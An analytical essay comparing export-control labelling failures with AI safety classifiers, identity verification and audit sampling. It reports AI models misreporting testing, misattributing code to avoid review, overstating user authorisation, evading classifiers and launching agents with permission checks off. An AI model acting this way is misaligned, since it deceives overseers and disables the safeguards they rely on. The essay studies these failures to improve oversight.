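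Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws and the behaviour lay within the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

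The episode gave Anthropic a strong reason to over-label. One reported miss took its best public model off the market for more than two weeks, while thousands of false flags had mostly brought complaints. An exporter usually has an incentive to under-label. The developer of an AI service has both incentives, and which is stronger may depend on which kind of error was in the news most recently.

A separate dispute concerned a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier AI models. Anthropic at first applied it without telling users, then apologised and made it visible, but warned that users might see more false positives, Fortune (2026) reported. The company's explanation, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was that a hidden safeguard can have a narrow target, while a visible one needs a wider margin to stay effective because people can work around it more easily.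 But users can't report a mistaken label they don't know about, so a hidden safeguard may also appear more accurate than it is.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what Fable 5's biology classifier should catch. The model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new rules describe harmless uses in detail and take account of comments from experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic retrained the classifier on examples based on these rules, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to Opus, a weaker model, fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly stay with Fable 5, while professional work in fields such as virology still goes to Opus. Anthropic says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and dual-use research, but gives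 no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of them.

The main change for security users came with Fable 5.1 in September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives from the security safeguards. In the illustrative example, that would cut the false flags from about 10,000 to 4,000, which is still 42 for each dangerous request caught. Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller safety margin.

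Part of the improvement came from a better criterion. The June rules had depended on how hard a flaw would be to find, which a classifier couldn't determine in advance. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in the source code that programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that users receive. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. A person's purpose won't always match the kind of file they have, but a classifier can detect which kind it is.

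Anthropic measured the change by sampling security-related traffic from two older models and having a language model label which sessions were purely defensive. It then counted how many of those each classifier blocked. This method is cheap and lets the company protect users' privacy, but Anthropic is judging one model by another's labels. If both misclassify the same kind of session, the error won't appear in the count. Having experts label a small random sample would give some idea of how often that happens.

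Anthropic's billing rules also hint at how accurate its classifiers are. Users still pay for a request when a classifier for biology or for the development of rival models blocks it before any answer appears. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that it charges in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked before an answer appears, which suggests that its security classifier still has a higher false positive rate. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest users also pay when a classifier blocks them by mistake.

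### Facts outside the conversation

Even a more accurate classifier can use only the facts it is given. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may intend to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it, and the code may not be theirs.

Suppose the 990 honest users and 10 attackers in the earlier example all send the same request, with the same history and files. A classifier that reads only the text has to treat them alike. If it allows the request, it misses all 10 attackers, and if it blocks the request, it stops all 990 honest users. Developers can choose between these errors, but training on the text can't remove both.

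In practice, users add explanations to their requests, and a false one can lead the model to assign a lower risk label. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Its reviewers also noticed that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to adopt an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Mythos 5.1 is a newer and more capable model, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model more sceptical.

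### Agents that rate their own actions

A model working as an agent may also have to label its own actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent finds a folder of old backups. The rules let it carry out routine actions but require permission for destructive ones. The agent can finish the job at once if it labels the deletion "routine", but if it labels it "destructive", it has to stop and wait for permission, which might be refused.

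An agent that labels its own task is in much the same position as an exporter with an order to fill. It doesn't earn a commission, but developers train it to complete tasks, and that training may lead it to favour whichever label lets the work continue. Bosch's managers relied for years on the advice that let them sell, and an agent could similarly settle on the reading of its instructions that lets it proceed.

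Anthropic has found several cases that fit this description and included them in its list of ways Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers. In one, the model reported a software release as healthy without checking enough. In another, it claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In a third, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review, and the false label would have exempted the code from that safeguard. Applied Materials also got origin wrong, in its case the origin of its Korean machines.

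While monitoring the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic says these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and believes the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal. A rate just below 0.01% would mean nearly 100 cases in a million outputs, and the figure covers only the cases that monitoring caught. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had also found agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

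Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity suggests that a more perceptive model might still fail in these ways. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions crossed a line. Researchers can misread activations, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the researchers' reading is correct, asking an agent to consider the risks before acting may do little good, because the agent has already recognised them.

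### Rating separately from acting

A second model that rates the action has no task to finish, so it should be less inclined than the acting model to find the action acceptable. ExploitBench gives some support for this. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 built complete attacks on more than half of the browser flaws, while Fable 5's separate classifiers flagged nearly every attempt. This shows that a separate system can flag work that the acting model is willing to carry out. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 misjudged the risk, since building the attacks was its assigned task and Anthropic offers the model to partners for security work.

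A separate rater also helps only to the extent that it and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly labels 5% of 10,000 risky actions as routine. If the rater also misses 5%, independently of the agent, both would mislabel 25 actions. If both models were trained on similar examples, or both relied on the same false statement in a file, the number could be close to 500. A rater from the same developer may well make the same mistakes as the agent.

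A designer can test why a model mislabels risk by having it rate each action twice, once as the model's own next step in a task it has nearly finished and once as an entry in an unrelated agent's log. If the model puts its own actions in lower risk tiers, having a task to finish is distorting its labels, and moving the rating to another model should help. If the tiers match but experts disagree with them, the model doesn't understand the risk, and a second copy of it will repeat the error.

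The information given to the rater matters as much as the choice of model. An agent that has overstated the user's permission will probably do so again when it describes the action. The rater should therefore receive the user's original words and the exact command, so it can compare what the user permitted with what the agent proposes. For the server with the old backups, it would receive a request to free up space and a command that permanently deletes a folder. It could send the command back for approval without knowing the agent's motives, but it still couldn't tell whether the requester had the right to delete the backups.

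## Checking a label before acting on it

A conversation alone doesn't show whether someone is allowed to delete a folder of backups or test a network. Export regulators, who face a similar problem, can classify an item themselves before it ships or presume it belongs in the higher tier until a trusted party shows otherwise. AI companies mostly check the requester's identity. An official ruling is the most definitive option but can take months, while an identity check is quicker but establishes less about the task.

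### What an official ruling settles

An exporter that doubts its own label may need a commodity jurisdiction determination from the State Department and then a classification from BIS. FLIR waited about eight months in 2013 for the State Department's ruling on its heat-sensing array, and Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, waited about three months in 2018. BIS classifications took an average of 201 days in fiscal 2023, so a company that needed both could wait most of a year.

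The ruling settles the product's tier only on the facts in the file, and FLIR obtained its ruling with false information. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a licence is needed for a particular buyer.

### Eight exports during a review

Keysight sold software that simulates electronic warfare so that engineers can test radar equipment. The company had itself classified the software as EAR99, the lowest tier. In November 2017 State Department officials told Keysight that the ITAR might apply and recommended that it ask for a ruling, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies*. Keysight filed its request on 4 January 2018, according to Torres Law's *ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022). It still believed its classification was correct and kept exporting the software as EAR99 while officials considered the question.

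In April the department ruled that the software was on the Munitions List, because it was directly related to electronic warfare test sets that the list controls. Keysight then began treating the software as an ITAR item, and in May it disclosed its earlier exports. The company appealed the ruling in August and lost in January 2019.

The State Department alleged that Keysight committed 24 violations between December 2015 and April 2018. Eight took place during the review and involved transfers to China, Russia, Japan, Israel and Canada. Fifteen of the 24 involved China or Russia, and the department concluded that these had harmed national security. Keysight settled for $6.6 million in August 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations (Reuters, 2021). The department suspended $2.5 million of the penalty on condition that the company spend it on compliance. The maximum penalty would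 have been about $28.7 million.

The law didn't clearly oblige Keysight to stop exporting during the review. The instructions on the State Department's request form "strongly encouraged" exporters to treat a product as subject to the ITAR while it was under review. An older statement on the department's website had said they must, but Miller & Chevalier note that the department withdrew it in 2018. Keysight could therefore rely on its own classification. When that classification turned out to be wrong, the department counted the eight exports as an aggravating factor.

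### When to hold a disputed item

The obvious lesson is to keep a disputed item in the higher tier until someone decides. Whether that is worth the delay depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that the ruling will favour the higher tier, H the harm from shipping without a licence if it does, and D the cost of the delay if it doesn't. Holding the item is the better choice when qH > (1 − q)D, or

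q > D ÷ (D + H)

Keysight's penalty came to $275,000 per alleged violation. If a three-month delay would have cost the company $25,000 on one sale, delaying the sale made sense whenever the chance of an adverse ruling was above 8.3%. The department that was going to decide had already raised doubts, so the chance was surely higher than that. The calculation leaves out the harm to national security, and including it would lower the threshold.

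A hold wouldn't have prevented most of the 24 violations, because 16 fell outside the review and at least half of the 24 probably predate the officials' first question. But the eight within the review were the easiest to avoid, since Keysight knew exactly which product was in doubt.

A serious argument against making such holds compulsory is that an exporter that must stop selling as soon as it asks a question has a good reason not to ask. A careful company that sends its doubts to BIS could lose half a year of sales to a rival that relies on its own reading. Compulsory holds would also let a competitor or an overcautious clerk block a product's sale by raising a vague objection.

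A designer can reduce both problems by letting the source of the doubt determine how much to hold. If someone independent gives a specific reason to doubt the label, as State did with Keysight and suppliers did with Bosch, the exporter should hold the item. If the exporter is merely being careful, it could hold only the sales for which the label matters most. Miller & Chevalier raise the possibility of limiting sales to certain countries. For Keysight, that might have meant continuing to sell to Canada but suspending sales to China, which would have required an ITAR licence that the government had a policy of denying. The Canadian sale would still have been a violation, though probably a less damaging one.

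### Chips that foundries must presume are controlled

Holding items one at a time requires someone to notice the doubt. For advanced chips, BIS wrote the doubt into the rule itself.

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and it may not know how powerful they are. Contracts can bar it from analysing the design files, and performance is hard to work out from those files. BIS had told foundries to watch for products with high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI processors use, and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance. A customer could also order dies, the individual pieces of silicon, that each stayed under the transistor limit, then pay another company to join them in one package that exceeded it.

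In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910B AI processor and found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The die matched one TSMC had made for the Chinese company Sophgo, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was investigating and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Both sides denied that TSMC had supplied Huawei through Sophgo, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. But in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, calls Sophgo a front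 company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip needs a licence for every destination if its maker used a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or a non-planar transistor design, as WSGR explains. According to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS chose this criterion because a foundry can verify its own manufacturing process immediately, without relying on the customer.

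The rule allows three ways to overcome the presumption, which WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out:

- The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorized" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the transistor count of the finished product.
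- An approved packaging company does the packaging and verifies the count.

To qualify by transistor count, the finished chip must normally have fewer than 30 billion. The original approved lists had 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel.

Under this rule, TSMC couldn't have relied on Sophgo's word. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't become an approved or authorised designer. If TSMC sent it unpackaged dies, as Moolenaar's letter suggests, no trusted party would have counted the transistors in the final product, and TSMC would have needed a licence.

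When the designer is on the approved list, the government still relies on the designer's statements about a chip's performance, after examining its compliance record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips. The presumption doesn't give anyone a better way to measure that performance. Authorised designers get a lighter check. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. The foundry fills in a form that covers, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone is overpaying. It must resolve any worrying answer before proceeding, and it reports to BIS every quarter.

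This lighter status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, designers could have kept it only by applying for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. A presumption creates a queue of applications because everyone it covers by mistake has to apply for an exemption.

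Foundries also had reason to wonder whether the rule was in force. Moolenaar complained in August 2026 that a May 2025 announcement had left it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. BIS had amended the deadline four months before his complaint, which suggests it regarded the rule as still in force.

### Fewer ways out from November 2026

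The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the doubt when it tightened the presumption on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) gives designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to 이 (2026), in the Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, these designers can now overcome it only through approved or authorised status, and no longer through a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging company.

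The change applies to designers that are located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. It also applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the routes closed to a designer depend on its location or its parent's headquarters. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia that order AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the count.

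Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the count. Suppose a company in Singapore designs a camera chip with 5 billion transistors, a sixth of the limit. Until November, its foundry could count the transistors and ship the chip. Now shipping the same chip requires either a licence or government approval of the company, even though nobody disputes the count. BIS has accepted more over-labelling of honest designers because it no longer trusts a count that buyers can get around by splitting their orders. The rule is interim, and companies can comment on it until January 2027.

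### Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic and OpenAI also place some security requests in a high-risk tier by default, but exempt approved users from that default. Both companies sort approved users into tiers too.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, which OpenAI calls Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three since October.

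| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, for work like malware analysis and checking patches | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | The organisation's identity, security skills and intended use |
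| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming software flaws | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development | Evidence of an established testing team, stricter account security |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |

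Anthropic requires fairly demanding evidence for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent test report, work statement or client reference. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A classifier can't detect whether a test has this approval. But the applicant makes the promise once, before the tests exist, so it is still a declaration, though one from an organisation with something to lose.

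Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits some actions in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps its biology safeguards in place. OpenAI warns that its systems may still block approved customers' requests if they look high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous. OpenAI's looser safeguards are off until an approved user switches them on. The user then chooses a tier for the work, which can't be higher than the one they were approved for.

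Both programmes restrict resale. OpenAI forbids approved customers from extending Daybreak to their own clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service, and clients of a managed service receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. If an approved firm keeps to these terms, an attacker can't get the looser model simply by becoming its customer.

### The case for checking identity

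Verified identity is useful mainly because it is harder for an attacker to obtain one than to write a sentence in a prompt. In the earlier example, 990 honest users and 10 attackers all want exploit code. Suppose 40% of the honest users and 5% of the attackers have an approval that covers this work. The approved group then has 396 honest users and an average of 0.5 attackers, so the malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.13%. Among the remaining users it rises to 1.6%, because that group includes 95% of the attackers but only 60% of the honest users.

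An approval that depends on a certified team or a year-old testing business is also harder to replace than an ordinary account. The service can check testers before the work begins, so approved ones don't have to prove themselves during a job.

Anthropic released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to a much narrower group, giving access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. One argument for a narrow release is that it makes leaks less likely. If one approved organisation in 500 lets its access leak, a programme with 50 members has about a 90% chance of no leaks, while one with 5,000 members would have about ten on average. A developer can also examine 50 organisations closely, and if those organisations maintain software that millions of people use, they can repair its flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

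The benefit shrinks as other developers catch up, and a hospital's security team has to wait while large technology companies go first. By October 2026 Anthropic had opened newer Mythos models to every tier of its verification programme, including individuals with Defense Access. Project Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic still limits the riskiest work to a small group, but lets more people use the model for other work.

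### What identity leaves open

The export cases show that a company's identity establishes little about its intent, and that identity checks are better at finding companies with almost no real business than genuine companies with a wrong label. Bosch, FLIR, Applied Materials and Keysight were all genuine companies with known addresses and compliance staff, and would have passed any identity check. Hao Global, the dormant company that bought Nvidia chips for smugglers, might have failed a check for recent clients or qualified staff, though it had been registered long enough to pass a check on its age.

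An AI service has the same difficulty with a verified tester who holds a grudge against a former client. An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists some organisational risks that the company considers, such as whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access and whether its main customers are military or intelligence agencies. Those questions are about the organisation as a whole, so they don't help with a single employee's request.

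Accounts can also change hands. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key whose credentials cannot be copied to another device, which makes remote theft much harder. The owner can still lend the key to a friend or log in and leave the computer unattended. Anthropic limits the number of users in its upper tiers, and Red Team and Specialized Access cover only the team named in the application. But Defense Access approval on a Team plan applies to every user in the organisation, whether or not they do security work.

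Some uses are hard to monitor after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that hosts Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, and for now only Bedrock customers with an exemption can join. Automated checks may still block exempt customers' requests as they arrive, but staff who later suspect a pattern of misuse have much less data to review. OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval, and customers who have zero data retention need an additional safety-processing setup to use GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model.

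### When declaration, identity and classifier disagree

None of the three sources is good enough to decide alone, but a simple rule can combine them. The classifier evaluates the requested action, the user's identity limits what they may ask for, and a declaration can reveal a danger that the other two missed.

Number the tiers from 1 to 4: ordinary secure coding, defensive work such as malware analysis, offensive work such as exploit development, and prohibited actions. Let c be the tier that the classifier assigns, d the tier that the user's own statements imply, and v the highest tier that the user's approval covers. Everyone starts with v = 1, and no approval reaches 4. The service answers in full if

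max(c, d) ≤ v

The rule takes the higher of c and d, so a statement can raise the tier but can't lower it. A user who says nothing worrying has d = 1.

| Request | c | d | v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown user wants exploit code and says a client authorised it | 3 | 1 | 1 | Hold |
| Approved red team wants the same code | 3 | 1 | 3 | Answer |
| Analyst with a defensive approval wants it | 3 | 1 | 2 | Hold |
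| Approved red team wants it but mentions that the network's owner hasn't agreed | 3 | 4 | 3 | Refuse |
| Unknown user asks how to install a patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | Answer |

Unlike a refusal, a hold still lets the service give a partial answer and tell the user which approval would cover the rest. If the user disputes the label with a specific fact, a person can review it, as the State Department reviewed Keysight's software. The request stays in the higher tier during the review.

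The designer has to define d narrowly. A statement that the work is authorised should leave d at 1, and only a harmful aim or an admission of missing permission should raise it. Otherwise the service would penalise honest explanations, as the models in Campbell and colleagues' study did. Each approval should cover only one subject, so that a malware analyst doesn't gain access to restricted virology.

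The rule holds many honest users in order to stop a few attackers. If the classifier puts all 1,000 exploit requests in tier 3, the service answers 396 honest users and holds 594, along with nine or ten attackers. That is about 63 honest users held for each attacker. Following the classifier alone would be worse, because the service would hold all 990 honest users. The classifier's false flags also affect the rule's decisions.

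Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. A tester hired for a one-week job can't wait that long. Neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier, so independent researchers have no route to offensive work. The checks can also fail. OpenAI had to remove Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and it told those users to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

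Approving more users would help as long as it didn't let in more attackers. If 80% of the honest users had approval, the service would hold 198 honest users instead of 594. For people who can't prove that they belong to an established team, a service could check permission for the particular job. Anthropic already asks applicants who use a cloud provider to run a command proving that they administer the account. A service could similarly ask a tester to have her client place a one-time code on the system she wants to attack, and then unlock exploit work for that system until the contract ends. An intruder who already controlled the system could place the code herself, but she would need the exploit much less.

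## Finding wrong labels afterwards

Checks beforehand miss some wrong labels, and most low-tier labels are never checked. Somebody has to find these mistakes later, which often took years in the export cases.

### How the known errors came to light

| Case | What exposed the error | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch, sensors sold to Huawei | The company's own investigation and self-disclosure | About four years |
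| FLIR, undervalued American components | An internal review of some cameras, then self-disclosure | At least five years |
| Keysight, radar-testing software | Doubts raised by State Department officials | About two years |
| RTX, military parts labelled as civilian | Self-disclosure, mostly of errors in businesses that joined the group through mergers | Up to nine years |
| Hao Global, smuggled AI chips | A criminal investigation | A year at most |

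Three of the five errors became public because the exporter reported itself. The table leaves out companies that never look for mistakes, or that look and keep quiet, so it doesn't show that companies are good at finding their own. It is also unclear what prompted some of these reviews. Bosch's staff had ignored warnings since 2020, and BIS doesn't explain in its order why the company finally investigated.

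The smugglers' scheme lasted the shortest time, even though they were the ones trying to hide, perhaps because investigators could compare their false papers with the goods. Comparing Bosch's sensors with their EAR99 label would have revealed nothing, because the label was correct.

### RTX and the company it inherited

RTX, an American aerospace and defence group, agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations of the ITAR. It had disclosed all of them voluntarily, according to *U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024). The State Department suspended half the penalty on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance. Export Compliance Daily's *RTX to Pay Record $200M to Settle Alleged Defense Export Control Violations* (2024) describes the settlement as one of the largest standalone export penalties the department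 has issued.

RTX took its present form in 2020, when Raytheon merged with United Technologies, which had bought the aircraft electronics maker Rockwell Collins in 2018. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, attributes most of the disclosures to old jurisdiction and classification errors at acquired and merged companies, mainly Rockwell Collins. Staff there had misunderstood the "specially designed" definition, particularly the exclusions that release some parts from the Munitions List, so they put military parts under the looser EAR.

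Rockwell Collins treated about 45 circuit board designs as EAR99, the lowest tier, and sent technical data about them to companies in China that would make the boards, JD Supra reports. The boards belonged on the Munitions List. The wrong label let sensitive data leave the country and thousands of Chinese-made boards go into military aircraft, including F-16 fighters, U-2 reconnaissance planes and the presidential jets known as Air Force One. The company's customers didn't learn where the boards came from until months or years later.

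One group of errors began with a 2015 memo about possibly selling certain radio circuit cards commercially. The sales never took place, but staff kept relying on the memo without checking whether the commercial product existed. The resulting exports of technical data to China continued until May 2023.

Labels also stayed in use after the people and companies that assigned them were gone. WTTL's *RTX*, which quotes the State Department's charging letter, describes a display housing for the F-22 fighter that somebody misclassified in 2018. In January 2023, the company sent technical data about it to Chinese employees in Shanghai.

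Elsewhere in the group, Raytheon wrongly exported parts and data for Tomahawk missiles and other weapons, mostly to friendly countries. Until May 2018 it gave the engineers who classified hardware no specific guidance on the "specially designed" rule. According to the charging letter, trade compliance leaders at Raytheon and its missile division knew that the division was misapplying one of the rule's exclusions and didn't take appropriate steps.

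United Technologies should have been alert to this kind of mistake, because the State Department had charged it in 2012 with failing to establish jurisdiction over its own products. Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* raises the question of how the company missed the same mistake when it examined Rockwell Collins before buying it. It may have done so because a buyer reads the target's files, and a file that labels a circuit board EAR99 looks normal.

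Some of the 750 violations involved laptops rather than classification errors. One employee took a laptop to Lebanon, a prohibited destination, on two trips and left the country off his travel request both times. He amended the records when he got back, but entered Lebanon as "Luban" for one trip and "Liban" for the other, and the compliance team didn't catch either. Another employee took a laptop to St Petersburg in 2021. The company's security team dismissed an alert about it because a newly installed tool had been producing many false alarms about location, and the company didn't block his access for another nine days.

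### When the wrong tier also means fewer records

In several cases RTX acknowledged that it had "failed to keep complete records" on the violations it was disclosing. The State Department said this was because the company had placed the items under the EAR and so hadn't kept the records that the ITAR requires. The mistake that caused the violations therefore also made them harder to count. The department added that there might be more violations that RTX hadn't disclosed, so the figure of 750 is a minimum.

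Any scheme that keeps fewer records for low tiers makes under-labelling look rarer than it is. Suppose an AI service labels 100,000 requests low-risk and 1,000 high-risk. If 1% of the low labels and 10% of the high labels are wrong, it has under-labelled 1,000 requests and over-labelled 100. If the service keeps every high-risk conversation but only 2% of the low-risk ones, a reviewer who reads everything on file will find 100 over-labelled requests and about 20 under-labelled ones. She will conclude that the service is much too strict, even though under-labelling is ten times as common as over-labelling.

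The remedy is to decide what to keep without looking at the label. A service could choose 1% of all requests at random before anything classifies them, and keep those in full. It could also store a short entry for every label, recording the tier, the version of the rules and the fact that decided it. These entries take little space and needn't contain the conversation. If an operator's statement about its customers later turns out to be false, the service can list every label that depended on it. Bosch would have needed the same kind of list to find each order that its staff released because of one email.

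Retrospective reviews also take time and money, which tempts companies to cover only what is still in use. In at least two cases, RTX checked its compliance with the conditions of its export authorisations only for those that were still active. It told the State Department that it didn't intend to review nearly 700 temporary import and export licences that had expired in the previous five years, citing the time and resources required and its view that active ones carried the greatest continuing risk. This approach is sensible for preventing further violations but is a poor way to find out what has already left the country.

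The settlement also gave RTX 15 months to review and verify the jurisdiction of every defence article made by the divisions concerned. The number of labels changed in that review would be more informative than the count of 750 violations, because it could be expressed as a share of all the articles reviewed.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Enforcement cases give the number of violations but not the number of labels the company got right, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. RTX had 750 violations, Bosch 109 and Keysight 24. The number of violations also isn't the number of mistakes, as Bosch's case showed.

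The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A company with good auditors may find and report 10 of its 20 errors, while a careless competitor finds none of its 200, so the careful company looks worse in the public record. Officials also look hardest at companies they already suspect, so a high error rate among those companies would overstate the rate among exporters generally. These two biases don't offset each other predictably. Even if BIS published how often its licensing determinations contradict the exporter's label, the figure would describe suspected violations, not ordinary trade.

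### What random tax audits can measure

Tax authorities face a similar problem, because taxpayers supply many of the facts that determine what they owe. Some authorities audit randomly chosen returns, so they can measure the problem better than export officials can.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax agency on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The agency thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest unaudited. Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer, a bank or some other third party had already reported to the agency, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The type of income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as sex or marital status, which suggests that most Danes reported their wages honestly because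 they had little chance of underreporting them without being caught.

The following year, the agency sent some people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income. They had no effect on income reported by third parties, which already contained almost no errors. The random audits therefore lowered the error rate as well as measuring it.

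American figures follow the same pattern. The US Internal Revenue Service's estimates for the tax years 2014 to 2016, which draw on random audits, put misreporting at

- 1% for wages and similar income, where a third party reports the amount and also withholds the tax;
- 6% for income that third parties substantially report but don't withhold tax from;
- 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of sole proprietors.

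These figures are shares of money, and they include honest mistakes as well as fraud. The agency also adjusts for income its auditors probably missed, so even a random audit doesn't produce a final figure. And small business owners differ from wage earners in more than their paperwork.

A second source that the labeller doesn't control matters for export labels and AI requests too, although the 55% figure shouldn't be applied to them. An employer who reports a wage is such a source, and so is a foundry that counts a chip's transistors itself or a client who confirms that a penetration test is authorised. A user's statement in a prompt is more like a sole proprietor's report of cash income, which no one else confirms. No one knows how often users' statements are false, and an AI service could find out only by checking a random sample against something outside the conversation.

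### How many labels to review

Reviewing a random sample is cheap when errors are fairly common. If a share r of low-tier labels is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 1% of labels are wrong, reviewing 299 randomly chosen requests gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 25 hours, whether the service handles a hundred thousand requests or a hundred million.

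| Share of low-tier labels that are wrong | Random reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A sample with no wrong labels is weaker evidence of accurate labeling than it may seem. If 0.5% of all labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 22% of the time. A sample of 300 is also too small to measure the error rate precisely. Finding three errors suggests a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

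The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong label. If they notice only half of the errors, they need 598 reviews instead of 299. Wrongly objecting to correct labels may matter more. A reviewer who does this for 2% of correct labels will report about six false errors in 300 reviews, compared with three real ones. The security experts who tested *CyberDualEval* disagreed in more than one in six comparisons about whether a request was safe, so a second person should check every error the first reviewer reports.

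Random review works badly for finding rare disasters. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier missed five dangerous ones and let about 990,000 requests through. A reviewer would have to read about 446,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. No service will review that many, so to find the worst cases it has to look where trouble is more likely, such as among requests that scored just below the classifier's threshold or came from accounts that somebody has complained about.

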